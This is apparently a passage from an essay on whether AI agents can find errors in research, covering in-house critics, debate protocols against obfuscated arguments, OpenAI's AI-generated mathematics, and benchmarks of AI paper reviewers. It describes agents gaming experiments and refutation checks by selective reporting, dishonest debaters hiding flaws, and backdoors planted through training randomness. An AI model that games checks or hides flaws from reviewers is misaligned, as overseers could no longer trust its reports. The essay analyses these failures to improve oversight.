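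Fa and Culjak propose that a claim should count as complete only when it comes with the best attempt to refute it. They want the agent that produced the analysis to also act as its critic, suggesting other explanations and running the checks most likely to break the result. They say that scientists have always known they should do this, but that the time was better spent writing the next paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with little effort, it can also attempt a refutation with little effort, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. They also want journals to require a runnable package with each submission and to encourage reviewers to use their own agents to test it.

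### The 20 configurations under attack

We can test this proposal on the earlier example of an agent that tries 20 useless configurations and reports the best. The winner shows a gain of about 1.9 points, all of it noise. The right attack is to rerun the winning configuration on fresh test data. Since its true effect is zero, the new gain will fail a 5% significance test 95% of the time, so a single rerun will usually expose the claim.

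Fa and Culjak's worry that agents cannot reach the real world hardly applies here, because the experiment is just another run of a program. It does apply to the vitamin D claim. A new survey would show whether the association was a fluke, but people who are often outdoors may have both more vitamin D and better moods, and a larger survey would have the same problem. For such claims, Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's result as a hypothesis until somebody does an experiment.

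But the critic has to choose the right attack. Suppose it reuses the old test data and checks whether the gain appears in both halves of the test set. This sounds like a sensible test of robustness. If the overall gain is $g$, the gains in two equal halves are $g+e$ and $g-e$, where $e$ is a standard normal variable independent of $g$. Both are positive whenever $|e|<g$, so for the winning configuration

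$$P(\text{gain in both halves}) = 2\Phi(1.9)-1 \approx 94\%.$$

A useless configuration chosen at random would pass only 25% of the time. The winner passes so easily because the agent selected it for its high score on the same data, and the luck that raised that score is present in both halves. An agent could therefore attach an honest report of a refutation attempt that had almost no chance of refuting anything.

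The agent can also game the right attack, as it gamed the original experiment. If it repeats the fresh test up to ten times and reports only a success, the useless configuration will pass with probability $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a system in which agents run a series of attempts to falsify a hypothesis and combine the results so that false positives stay below a set rate. That guarantee holds only if every attempt enters the calculation, so someone other than the agent whose result is being tested has to fix the number of attempts in advance or keep the record of them.

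### Does an in-house critic count as a red team?

A critic meets parts of the definition of a red team even if the producer's own operator runs it on the same model and with the same aim of finishing the paper. The operator can give it complete access, including to the run log, and instruct it to find faults. The operator's role in setting it up does not disqualify it, since Coles helped to organise the attack on his own manuscript.

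Using the same model for every role is more of a problem. The Challenge recruited people with different training, and at least one major issue was found by somebody outside psychology. In AutoResearchClaw's tests, GPT-5.3-codex filled every role, so the Skeptic and the Optimist had different instructions but the same training. When the developers increased a panel from three agents to five, the hypotheses became only 8% more diverse because the added agents largely repeated the others. A team of five social psychologists from one laboratory would have a similar weakness, but most people would still call it a red team, even if they thought it was a poor one.

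An in-house critic does not count as a red team because it shares the author's aim. The Challenge's organisers refused to offer co-authorship because they did not want critics who would lose something if the paper failed. An agent has no career to protect, but it can be affected in much the same way if it is told to get the paper finished, or if its operator keeps whichever version of it finishes the most papers. A panel like AutoResearchClaw's is better described as self-criticism. It may well improve the paper, as a careful author's second reading does, but an outsider has no more reason to rely on it than on the author's word.

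An operator could get much closer to a red team without changing the model. It could run the critic separately with no instruction to finish anything, let it order new experiments, and send its objections to an adjudicator outside the pipeline who can stop the paper. Liu and colleagues put the cost of a whole AutoResearchClaw run at $3 to $15, so money is not much of an obstacle, though the adjudicator's time would cost more. The operator would still write the critic's instructions, and could make them lenient. The organisers of the Challenge drew their critics by lot and promised to publish a summary of the criticism with the authors' replies. An operator who published the critic's instructions and full reports would similarly let outsiders judge how hard it had tried to find flaws.

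Fa and Culjak's proposal for journals comes closer to a red team than their proposal for producers. A reviewer's agent works for somebody who gains nothing from the paper's success, and an editor can act on what it finds. Its weakness is that the reviewer gets only what the producer chose to submit, which in the 20-configuration example might include neither the run log nor any fresh test data.

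## Whether finding errors is easier than producing research

Whether it makes sense for agents to check other agents' research depends on how hard it is to find errors using the data, code and run log, compared with doing the research. People use "finding errors" for three different tasks, which can differ greatly in difficulty.

### Confirming, locating and certifying

Confirming means deciding whether a reported error is real. Locating means finding an error that nobody has reported. Certifying means establishing that no serious error remains.

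Anyone with Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet open can confirm within a minute that a formula leaves out five countries. Finding that mistake took Herndon much longer. Certifying the whole spreadsheet would have taken longer still, because most of the distortion came from other problems.

The same ordering holds for a proof of 200 steps, assuming a competent reader recognises a wrong step on reading it. Confirming a reported error requires reading one step. Finding a single wrong step by reading in random order takes about 100 steps on average, and certifying a sound proof requires reading all 200.

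A bounty pays people to locate errors, and its adjudicator confirms them. But someone who wants to build on a paper needs to know whether anything serious is left. If nobody reports an error, how reassuring is that? Let $\pi$ be the chance that a paper contains a serious error before anyone looks, and $r$ the chance that the hunters would find it. If they find nothing, the chance that the error is there anyway is

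$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 30%. Hunters who find half of all serious errors reduce the risk to 18%, and hunters who find 80% reduce it to 8%. To get it below 1%, they would have to find about 98%. Six hunters who each find half would manage this if they missed errors independently. If they all tend to miss the same errors, the last few hunters add very little.

### The case that checking is easier

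Jan Leike wrote *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) while he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He wanted AI systems to produce alignment research and people to evaluate it. This saves labour only if evaluating research is easier than producing it, and Leike argues that evaluation is easier across a wide range of fields.

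The clearest examples come from computing. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking an answer takes a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, mentions Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

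Leike's other examples are less formal. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well. Employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes, and if they could not judge them at all, promotions would be more or less random. For research, he uses NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where he estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to produce and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

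Chance alone could produce much of that agreement. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would agree on $0.25^2+0.75^2$, or 62.5%, of them. The reviewers' agreement was only about two-fifths of the way from there to 100%. Twelve hours also rarely leaves time to rerun anything, so both committees could miss the same error and accept the paper.

Error hunters have a further advantage when an argument is a chain, because one broken step is enough to refute it. A producer who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a flawless 200-step proof only 13% of the time. In the other 87% of cases there is something to find, and the hunter does not need to be able to write the proof. (The theorem may still be true, of course, but the producer has not proved it.)

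In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike applies the principle to software. People often miss subtle bugs in a large code base, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real. This is a good argument that people can confirm errors, but it relies on the second model to find them.

### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that checking is not easier than producing in general. His counterexample is programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a single word halts. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it halts. Wentworth thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from NP, a class of problems defined by how easy their solutions are to check. Because of that definition, NP isn't evidence of how often checking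 is easy elsewhere.

Defenders of the principle can reply that nobody needs to check every possible program. A client who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that does not obviously halt and ask for a simpler one. The operator of a research agent could likewise refuse any analysis that the available checkers cannot follow.

This works well if the producer is trying to be understood, but less well if it is trying to get past the checker or if somebody has selected its work for doing so. A commenter on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* objects to handing alignment research to AI on the grounds that rewarding work that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards work that fools the reviewer. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 10% of faulty proofs, and an agent makes 20 attempts at a theorem it cannot prove. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the probability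 that at least one faulty proof passes is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The agent then submits that proof. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, as it can when an agent reports the best of 20 useless configurations.

Leike accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. He writes that someone who controls only the random numbers in a model's training can plant a hidden weakness in it, and that a reviewer who has never heard of the trick would miss it. He also leaves open how much easier it is to evaluate code than to write it when the reviewer cannot safely run it. Rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw, in which case certifying the program would take about as much work as producing it.

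This disagreement matters for how widely work can be delegated. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, thinks checking is generally easy, and says that delegating work would be viable in a very general sense if checking is easy. But Leike's and Wentworth's arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Leike's software example is about confirming an error and Wentworth's is about certifying that a program has a certain property. It can be easy to confirm every reported bug in a program even when it is impossible to establish that no bugs are left.

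Even where checking research is easier than producing it, the difference may be too small to help. *Note on something from the superalignment section* distinguishes the claim that evaluating automated research will be somewhat easier than doing it from the claim that it will be easier by enough to matter. Its author doubts that being able to tell terrible papers from the rest would be enough.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

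Sometimes an error hunter knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Researchers met this problem while studying debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a less capable human judges. In the recursive version, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other has to know which one to challenge. They repeat this with each challenged claim until the disagreement is small enough for the human to settle.

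Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose $x$ is the product of two very large primes, and the debater claims that $x$ is prime. A standard test quickly shows both sides that the claim is false, but it doesn't produce a factor. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor of $x$. If the ranges run up to the square root of $x$, exactly one of these claims is false. If each round splits the chosen range into ten, a challenger who has to guess has a one in a billion chance of picking the false claim nine rounds in a row. Anyone who had the factor could confirm the error instantly, but finding the factor is the problem that Cook calls practically impossible.

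This is an obfuscated argument, which has many plausible steps and a flaw that neither side can locate. Such arguments also arose unplanned in earlier experiments with debate.

Leike does not think the prime-number example is much of a threat, because one can explain the standard test to the judge, who can then accept it as sufficient evidence. Error bounties could likewise accept evidence that a paper is wrong without requiring the hunter to find the faulty line. For example, a hunter might show that the paper's main result contradicts an established theorem. A bounty that pays only for faulty lines would exclude that report, even though users of the paper need to know that the result is wrong.

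The harder cases are those in which there is no such test. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors deal with them by changing the challenger's job:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true, but does not have to say which one is false.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until a human can judge what remains.

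The prover gains points if it is right about the direction of the estimator's mistake, in proportion to the size of the mistake, and loses points if it is wrong. Suppose there are ten subclaims, one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator says that each is 90% likely to be true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. Its average gain is

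$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0.$$

Hiding the flaw no longer helps, because the prover would have to know where it is to beat the estimator.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing. The amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few. An honest prover can also win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot change the conclusion much. In their example, two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, so the claim that most studies favour it would still hold if a tenth of the studies were found to be seriously flawed. An argument that needs every one of many uncertain steps to hold is far more fragile, and the protocol may reject it even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept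 this limitation because the protocol can't tell a correct argument of this kind from a false one.

These theorems are about idealised players and do not establish that language models trained on such debates would behave the same way. The paper's history is also a reason for caution about certifying mathematics by reading it. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the six authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the error.

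A useful rule for checking research agents is to reject work when the producer can't resolve doubts about it. In Brown-Cohen's software example, the programmer has to supply enough tests to make the code believable, and the reviewer can reject it without finding a bug. Leike similarly argues for throwing out code that depends on a model's unexplained intuition if the model can't provide evidence for it. Both rules will discard some correct work, but that matters less for an agent that can try again the same day than for a doctoral student who has spent three years on a proof.

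### From machine-checked proofs to conceptual claims

The gap between the three tasks depends on the kind of research. A machine-checked proof comes closest to complete certification, because nobody needs to search it for a broken step. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs so that a computer can check every step. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an unreleased model, with a Lean proof for each. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", the word that stands in for an unproved step in Lean.

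Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Zvi points out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the existence of Lean proofs does not mean all ten results prove what they claim to. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) also raises the possibility of added axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. A formal statement can also mislead readers who don't know Lean's conventions. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 3 − 5 equals 0, so it will accept a proof that $a-b$ is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction. Still, reading the statement and its definitions usually takes much less work than reading the proof, and OpenAI's ten results filled 249 pages.

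A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. This time many results had no Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had one.

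OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a single wrong sign in one invalidated an argument there and a construction that the other two had taken from it. The company also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the sign error in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. The error is easy to confirm, but it got past whatever checks OpenAI made before publication.

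OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the total, but that figure is a poor guide to how many errors remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven relevant and found only one formally verified.

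Some manuscripts are hard to check because they are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the release, and its response described one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". An adjudicator could not use that response, because it neither identifies a faulty step nor shows that the result is false.

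A checker can come close to certifying a spreadsheet by redoing the calculation. If an independent calculation from the same data gives a different answer, at least one of the two is wrong, and the checker can usually find where the calculations diverge by comparing intermediate figures. If the answers match, an error in the formulas is unlikely, unless both calculations contain the same one. The checker cannot tell from recalculation whether the original data were right. Recalculation also takes about as long as the original calculation, though this hardly matters when an agent can do it in minutes.

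A statistical analysis is harder to check because a different answer need not mean that anyone made a mistake. If an analyst faces ten choices with two defensible options each, such as whether to exclude a group of participants or adjust for income, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible analyses. An agent can run them all, which is more than most human reviewers would attempt, but somebody still has to decide which are sensible and what to conclude if 700 support the claim and 324 do not. Even confirming that a choice was an error can be difficult, as it was with Reinhart and Rogoff's weighting of countries.

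For an experiment, confirming an error may require new data. In the 20-configuration example, a hunter might suspect that the reported gain of 1.9 points is noise but be unable to tell from the paper. One rerun on fresh test data will usually expose a useless configuration. But a configuration with a true gain of 1.9 points would also fail a 5% significance test about 40% of the time, since a single measurement has a standard deviation of one point. A hunter who wants to recognise real gains of this size 95% of the time has to average three reruns:

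$$\Phi\!\left(1.9\sqrt{3}-1.645\right)\approx 95\%.$$

Three runs are far fewer than the 20 that produced the claim. But if an honest producer had needed only one run, checking would take three times as many runs as producing. Those extra runs are a greater burden when each one involves patients or takes years. Leike considers an AI system that designs a drug but cannot explain why it works. Human trials would be the only way to evaluate the drug, and they could still miss side effects that appear very slowly.

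Conceptual claims, such as the claim that a definition captures what people mean by honesty, are the hardest to check. A critic can offer a counterexample, and the producer can reply that the definition was never meant to cover it. No experiment would decide between them. Leike himself says that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any conceptual piece is real progress, and *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* identifies the difference between research that is easier and harder to evaluate as an important obstacle to automating the field. Leike does have a good argument that conceptual work can be evaluated. If it couldn't be, human researchers would be unable to convince one another, and someone who had solved the alignment problem could not persuade others to use the solution. But convincing one another may take researchers years, which is little help to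 an adjudicator who has to decide within a week whether to pay for an error report.

### Measuring the gap

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure the gap between production and criticism. They trained a language model to criticise summaries, and people found 50% more flaws with its help than without it. Leike thought this a surprisingly strong result for a model that was no better than people at the task. However, we can't tell from the percentage how many flaws people still missed, because going from two flaws to three is a 50% increase whether the summary contains three flaws or thirty.

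The same work compared a model's ability to judge whether an answer was flawed (discrimination) with its ability to describe the flaw (critique). A large gap between the two would suggest that the model could recognise flaws it failed to report. Leike says the gap was surprisingly small, but he was worried that it did not shrink as the models got larger.

In 2024 OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model it trained partly on programs into which people had inserted bugs. CriticGPT helped people find bugs, but it also reported some that did not exist, so a person still had to confirm its findings.

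By 2026, AI models could attempt research mathematics, but they produced proofs more easily than correct proofs. First Proof is a set of ten unpublished research problems from 11 mathematicians. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink confidently gave proofs for all ten, of which two held up under expert review. If those systems had been able to judge their own work as well as the experts did, they could have withheld the other eight. They might have judged proofs better as dedicated critics, told to look for flaws and with no proof of their own to finish.

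Finding errors was not easy for the experts either. OpenAI tried the ten problems with an internal model and, after getting feedback from experts, believed that at least six of the model's proofs were probably correct. Mathematicians soon identified possible holes in at least one of the six. "Correctness is hard to establish without expert review," according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), and here a first round of expert feedback was not enough to establish it.

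Comparing a model's success rates at producing and judging work can also mislead. If only 20% of its proofs are correct, it can judge 80% of them correctly by rejecting them all. It would then seem four times better at judging than at producing, even though rejecting everything takes no skill. A useful judge has to accept correct proofs as well as reject faulty ones. Even a judge that accepts 90% of correct proofs and only 10% of faulty ones would, out of 100 proofs, accept 18 of the 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 faulty ones, so nearly a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If 80 of the 100 proofs were correct, fewer than 3% of those the same judge accepted would be wrong.

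Time is a cruder measure than accuracy, but it shows how much changes when agents become the producers:

| Work | Hours to produce | Hours to check | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS paper | Over 1,000 | About 12 | People |
| OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | About 88 | About 17 | AI system and Lean |
| One of OpenAI's October results | About 3 | 12, if reviewers spend as long as they do at NeurIPS | People |

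The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and there is a $1 million prize for solving it. The times come from Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, and the 17 hours include translating the proof into Lean. Despite this translation, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, called the problem "apparently" solved and said that the proof still needed analysis and verification, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

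Checking took roughly an eightieth of the authors' time at NeurIPS and a fifth of the model's time for Navier–Stokes. For the October results, it would take four times as long as production. Three hours of a model's thinking is not the same as three hours of a person's, and its cost depends on the price of computing. At 12 hours each, the 722 manuscripts would take one reviewer about five years of full-time work, and a difficult proof can easily take longer than 12 hours to check. Finding errors may well need less talent than proving theorems, but people will fall behind producers that work this fast unless AI systems can do most of the searching and leave people a manageable number of reports to confirm.

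## How well AI systems find errors in papers

Researchers measure an AI system's recall by planting errors in real papers and counting how many it finds. To measure its precision, they run it on unaltered papers and ask experts whether each error it flags is real.

Planting errors in a paper shows how many of them an AI system misses, but it doesn't measure false alarms. If the system flags something that nobody planted, it may have found a real mistake in the original paper, and only an expert can tell. Experts who check the flags in an unaltered paper can identify false alarms, but they learn nothing about the errors the system missed. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones scientists make.

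Some researchers test AI systems on errors that authors have admitted, instead of planting errors. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) starts with 6,018 papers whose authors withdrew them from a preprint server because of critical errors. Many withdrawal notes were too vague to use, and filtering left 1,225 cases. These errors are real, but the set includes only errors that someone had already found.

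### Flags in published papers

For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, and ran it on 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations. One run of the model listed the mistakes, and a second checked the list to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

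To measure precision, the researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. One confirmed flag concerned a 2018 paper that gave the size of a public data set as 30 million pairs, when it has about 0.3 million. The checker could not search the web, so it must have known the true size from its training. (The people who confirmed the flags had also built the checker, and outsiders might have been stricter.)

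To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across all 2,500 papers. If its precision of 83.2% and recall of 60% held for all of them, the average paper would contain about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or 6.5, objective mistakes. This is a rough estimate, since real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones.

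Most of the mistakes are minor. The human annotators judged 86 of the 263 to be substantive, meaning that they could change some results, alter how readers interpret them, or seriously confuse a typical reader. The checker labelled 76 as substantive, including 62 of those 86. Its label was right about four times in five, but it failed to label 28% of the mistakes that the annotators considered substantive.

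A third of confirmed mistakes being substantive is more than one should expect in general, because the 60 papers came only from those in which the checker had already flagged a substantive mistake. About 27% of the 2,500 papers had such a flag. If precision is the same elsewhere, the share of correct flags that the checker would label substantive across the whole collection is about

$$\frac{0.27\times 76/60}{4.66\times 0.832}\approx 9\%.$$

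### Recall on planted errors

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to plant errors intended to undermine the main claims of 623 papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro separately listed each paper's claims and then rewrote one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. Each model then looked for its own errors, and the researchers discarded any that it found. This left 713 pairs of a paper and an error. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 110 of 118 errors were valid.

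Five models read the altered papers and listed up to ten suspect passages in order of importance. GPT-5 did best. Its first choice was correct in 9.0% of cases, at least one of its first three in 19.2%, and at least one on its full list in 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's full list included a correct passage in only 19.8% of cases, partly because it usually listed just four.

The filtering makes these figures look worse. When GPT-5 searched for 1,358 of its own errors, it found 726, or 53%, and those were the ones that the researchers threw out. In the final test it found 31% of the remaining errors it had planted, although it had missed all of them the first time. Two attempts would therefore have found roughly two-thirds of the 1,358. (The attempts were not quite alike. GPT-5 knew during the filtering that somebody had broken a claim, while the final test graded its answers more leniently.)

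*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared complete reviewing systems on papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best was OpenAIReview, an open-source program that checks one passage at a time against the neighbouring text and a running summary of the paper's definitions, equations and claims. With GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, it found 71.6% of the planted errors. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% when given a single prompt to review the whole paper. Reviewer3, a commercial system, found 26.5%, but it makes only a handful of comments per paper, so it has fewer chances to catch a planted error.

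The most detailed test is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and made three altered copies of each. They inserted 357 errors in total, normally one wrong citation, one wrong number, one mathematical error and one more general error per copy. Twelve systems, including SKEPTHICAL, which the researchers had built themselves, reviewed the altered copies and a clean copy of each paper.

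| Test | Planted errors | Best hunter | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 | GPT-5, up to ten guesses | 39.1% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 | Checker built on GPT-5 | 60.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Errors in 24 papers | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | SKEPTHICAL | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% |

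Newer models probably explain some of the rise down the table, but GPT-5 produced both the 39% and the 60%, so the choice of errors also matters a lot.

The instructions matter too. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked for a referee report in a single sentence, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the astrophysics errors and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%. With detailed instructions on what to check, Gemini found 37.3% and Claude found 53.3%. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports results for systems that wrote general reviews of 115 papers, each containing one planted reasoning error. The best system listed the error among the paper's weaknesses in 27% of cases, and the reviewer from The AI Scientist v2, one of the research agents discussed earlier, did so in 21%. The best system had identified some of the other errors but left them out of its final review. This is a good reason to give an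 AI system that looks for errors the same narrow brief as a human red team.

### Kinds of error and severity

Wrong citations were the hardest errors to find in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues. The table shows the percentage found by the three strongest systems, with astrophysics first and machine learning second. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run programs. Both it and GPT-5.5 had the detailed instructions.

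| Kind of error | SKEPTHICAL | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7 / 53.3 | 18.2 / 57.8 | 26.7 / 60.0 |
| Numbers | 80.0 / 91.1 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 91.1 / 86.7 |
| Mathematics | 73.8 / 77.8 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 71.4 / 71.1 |
| General | 82.2 / 84.4 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 55.6 / 75.6 |

Other studies disagree about whether AI systems are better or worse at finding mathematical errors than other kinds. Bianchi and colleagues' checker did best on formulas, finding 67% of the errors in them and 56% of those in the text, though with only 90 errors the difference could be chance. OpenAIReview did worst on small edits to formulas and numbers, such as a flipped sign or a changed subscript. It found only 47% of these, compared with 85% of planted flaws in experimental design or analysis and 83% of false claims. Small edits may be harder to notice because they can change a single character,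 whereas a flawed experiment usually takes several sentences to describe.

Zubeldia and colleagues also planted errors at three levels, which they call subtle, clear and blatant. On average, systems found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Excluding two systems that found almost nothing, the average rose from 54% for subtle errors to 72% for blatant ones among numerical errors in astrophysics, and from 9% to 24% among citation errors. For general errors, systems found 54% of the subtle ones, 41% of the clear ones and 69% of the blatant ones. The rate for subtle errors was higher than for clear ones because many of the subtle errors were typos, which are easy to spot. The lower rate for clear errors is worrying because they included references to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper, and some of AutoResearchClaw's papers contained numbers that matched no measurement.

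These levels mostly describe how glaring an error is, whereas a bounty's severity grades depend on how much the error changes the conclusion. One blatant error changed "14 dwarf spheroidal galaxies" to 140 in an abstract. Anyone who reads on will see 14 in the table, and the error doesn't affect the analysis. A wrong coefficient counts as subtle, but it could ruin a result, so better recall on blatant errors doesn't show better recall on the errors that matter most. The errors in FLAWS were meant to be fatal, and the best model found only 39% of them, although the filtering makes that figure hard to interpret. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes another approach, in which a program maps each paper's content as a network and uses the map to grade the errors it plants.

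### How SKEPTHICAL checks a paper

SKEPTHICAL uses several language models, but it does not rely only on their reading of the paper. It has four parts, which work at the same time:

- **Citations:** A model picks up to ten important statements that depend on a reference, and later up to three more that look suspicious. The program downloads the cited papers, and another model judges whether each one supports the statement.
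- **Mathematics:** A model extracts the central equations and writes code to test them, and a model from another company checks that the code matches the paper. Computer algebra software, which manipulates symbols by fixed rules, then tests whether the equations hold. A separate program checks the units.
- **Numbers:** Two models list numerical statements independently, and the program keeps only those on which they agree. Ordinary code then does the arithmetic, such as adding up a column to see whether it matches the printed total.
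- **General issues:** Two models work through a checklist, and a third reads the paper without one.

Retrieval helped most with citation errors in astrophysics, where SKEPTHICAL found 46.7% of them and no other system in the main comparison found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but according to its logs it never did. In machine learning, SKEPTHICAL had no advantage. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models were trained on enough of that literature to detect, for example, that an author has credited a famous method to the wrong paper. A different model planted the errors in each field, which may also explain part of the contrast. If Zubeldia and colleagues are right, retrieval will probably be most useful in new or obscure fields.

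Running code helped Claude Opus 4.7 find numerical and mathematical errors in astrophysics papers. By reading alone, it found 79% of the numerical errors and 55% of the mathematical ones. As Claude Code, with the same instructions and the ability to run programs, it found 91% and 71%, and wrote 21 substantial scripts. With the same tools but without the detailed instructions, it wrote none.

The case for using computer algebra to find errors is weaker than the case for checking numbers. SKEPTHICAL's astrophysics reviews identified 31 of the planted mathematical errors, but its mathematics part found only 7 of these. The models that read the whole paper found most of the others. By contrast, the part that checks numbers found 27 of the 36 numerical errors identified in the reviews. Computer algebra can show that one line does not follow from another, but a consistent derivation can still start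 from the wrong equation. SKEPTHICAL uses a model to compare starting equations with the standard versions, so this check again depends on the model's training.

SKEPTHICAL's overall lead also depends on what it is compared with. GPT-5.5 with a shorter prompt of 471 words found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine learning errors, against SKEPTHICAL's 70.6% and 76.7%, and these differences are well within the noise. A SKEPTHICAL review costs $2.41, while a single call to a model costs around 50 cents. The extra money seems to buy fewer false alarms. On the clean astrophysics papers, 17.1% of the flags from GPT-5.5 with the short prompt were clearly false, compared with 2.8% of SKEPTHICAL's.

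### False alarms

Even that comparison needs some care because Zubeldia and colleagues used SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics part to decide whether mathematical flags were correct, so it could repeat its reviewing mistakes when judging the flags. This matters because mathematical flags accounted for half of all false alarms. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of general flags.

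Panels of language models judged the flags about general issues and often disagreed with one another. The researchers did not check the verdicts on false alarms against a human's, and flags that the panels found ambiguous do not count as false. The rate of under 10% for most systems is therefore probably a lower limit. (They did have one person check the other half of the test, whether a review had found a planted error, for a single paper. That person agreed with the panel in 127 of 132 cases, and in the other five the panel had been too generous.)

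Users of a public version of OpenAIReview provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,360 reviews, which contained 27,587 comments, or about 20 each. Users voted on only 690 comments, approving 407 and rejecting 283. The researchers had a language model sort the rejected comments by the likely reason:

| Likely reason for rejection | Comments |
|---|---|
| False alarm | 109 |
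| Correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 |
| Trivial complaint | 49 |
| Unreasonable demand for detail | 43 |
| Garbled text from reading the file | 18 |
| Unclear | 1 |

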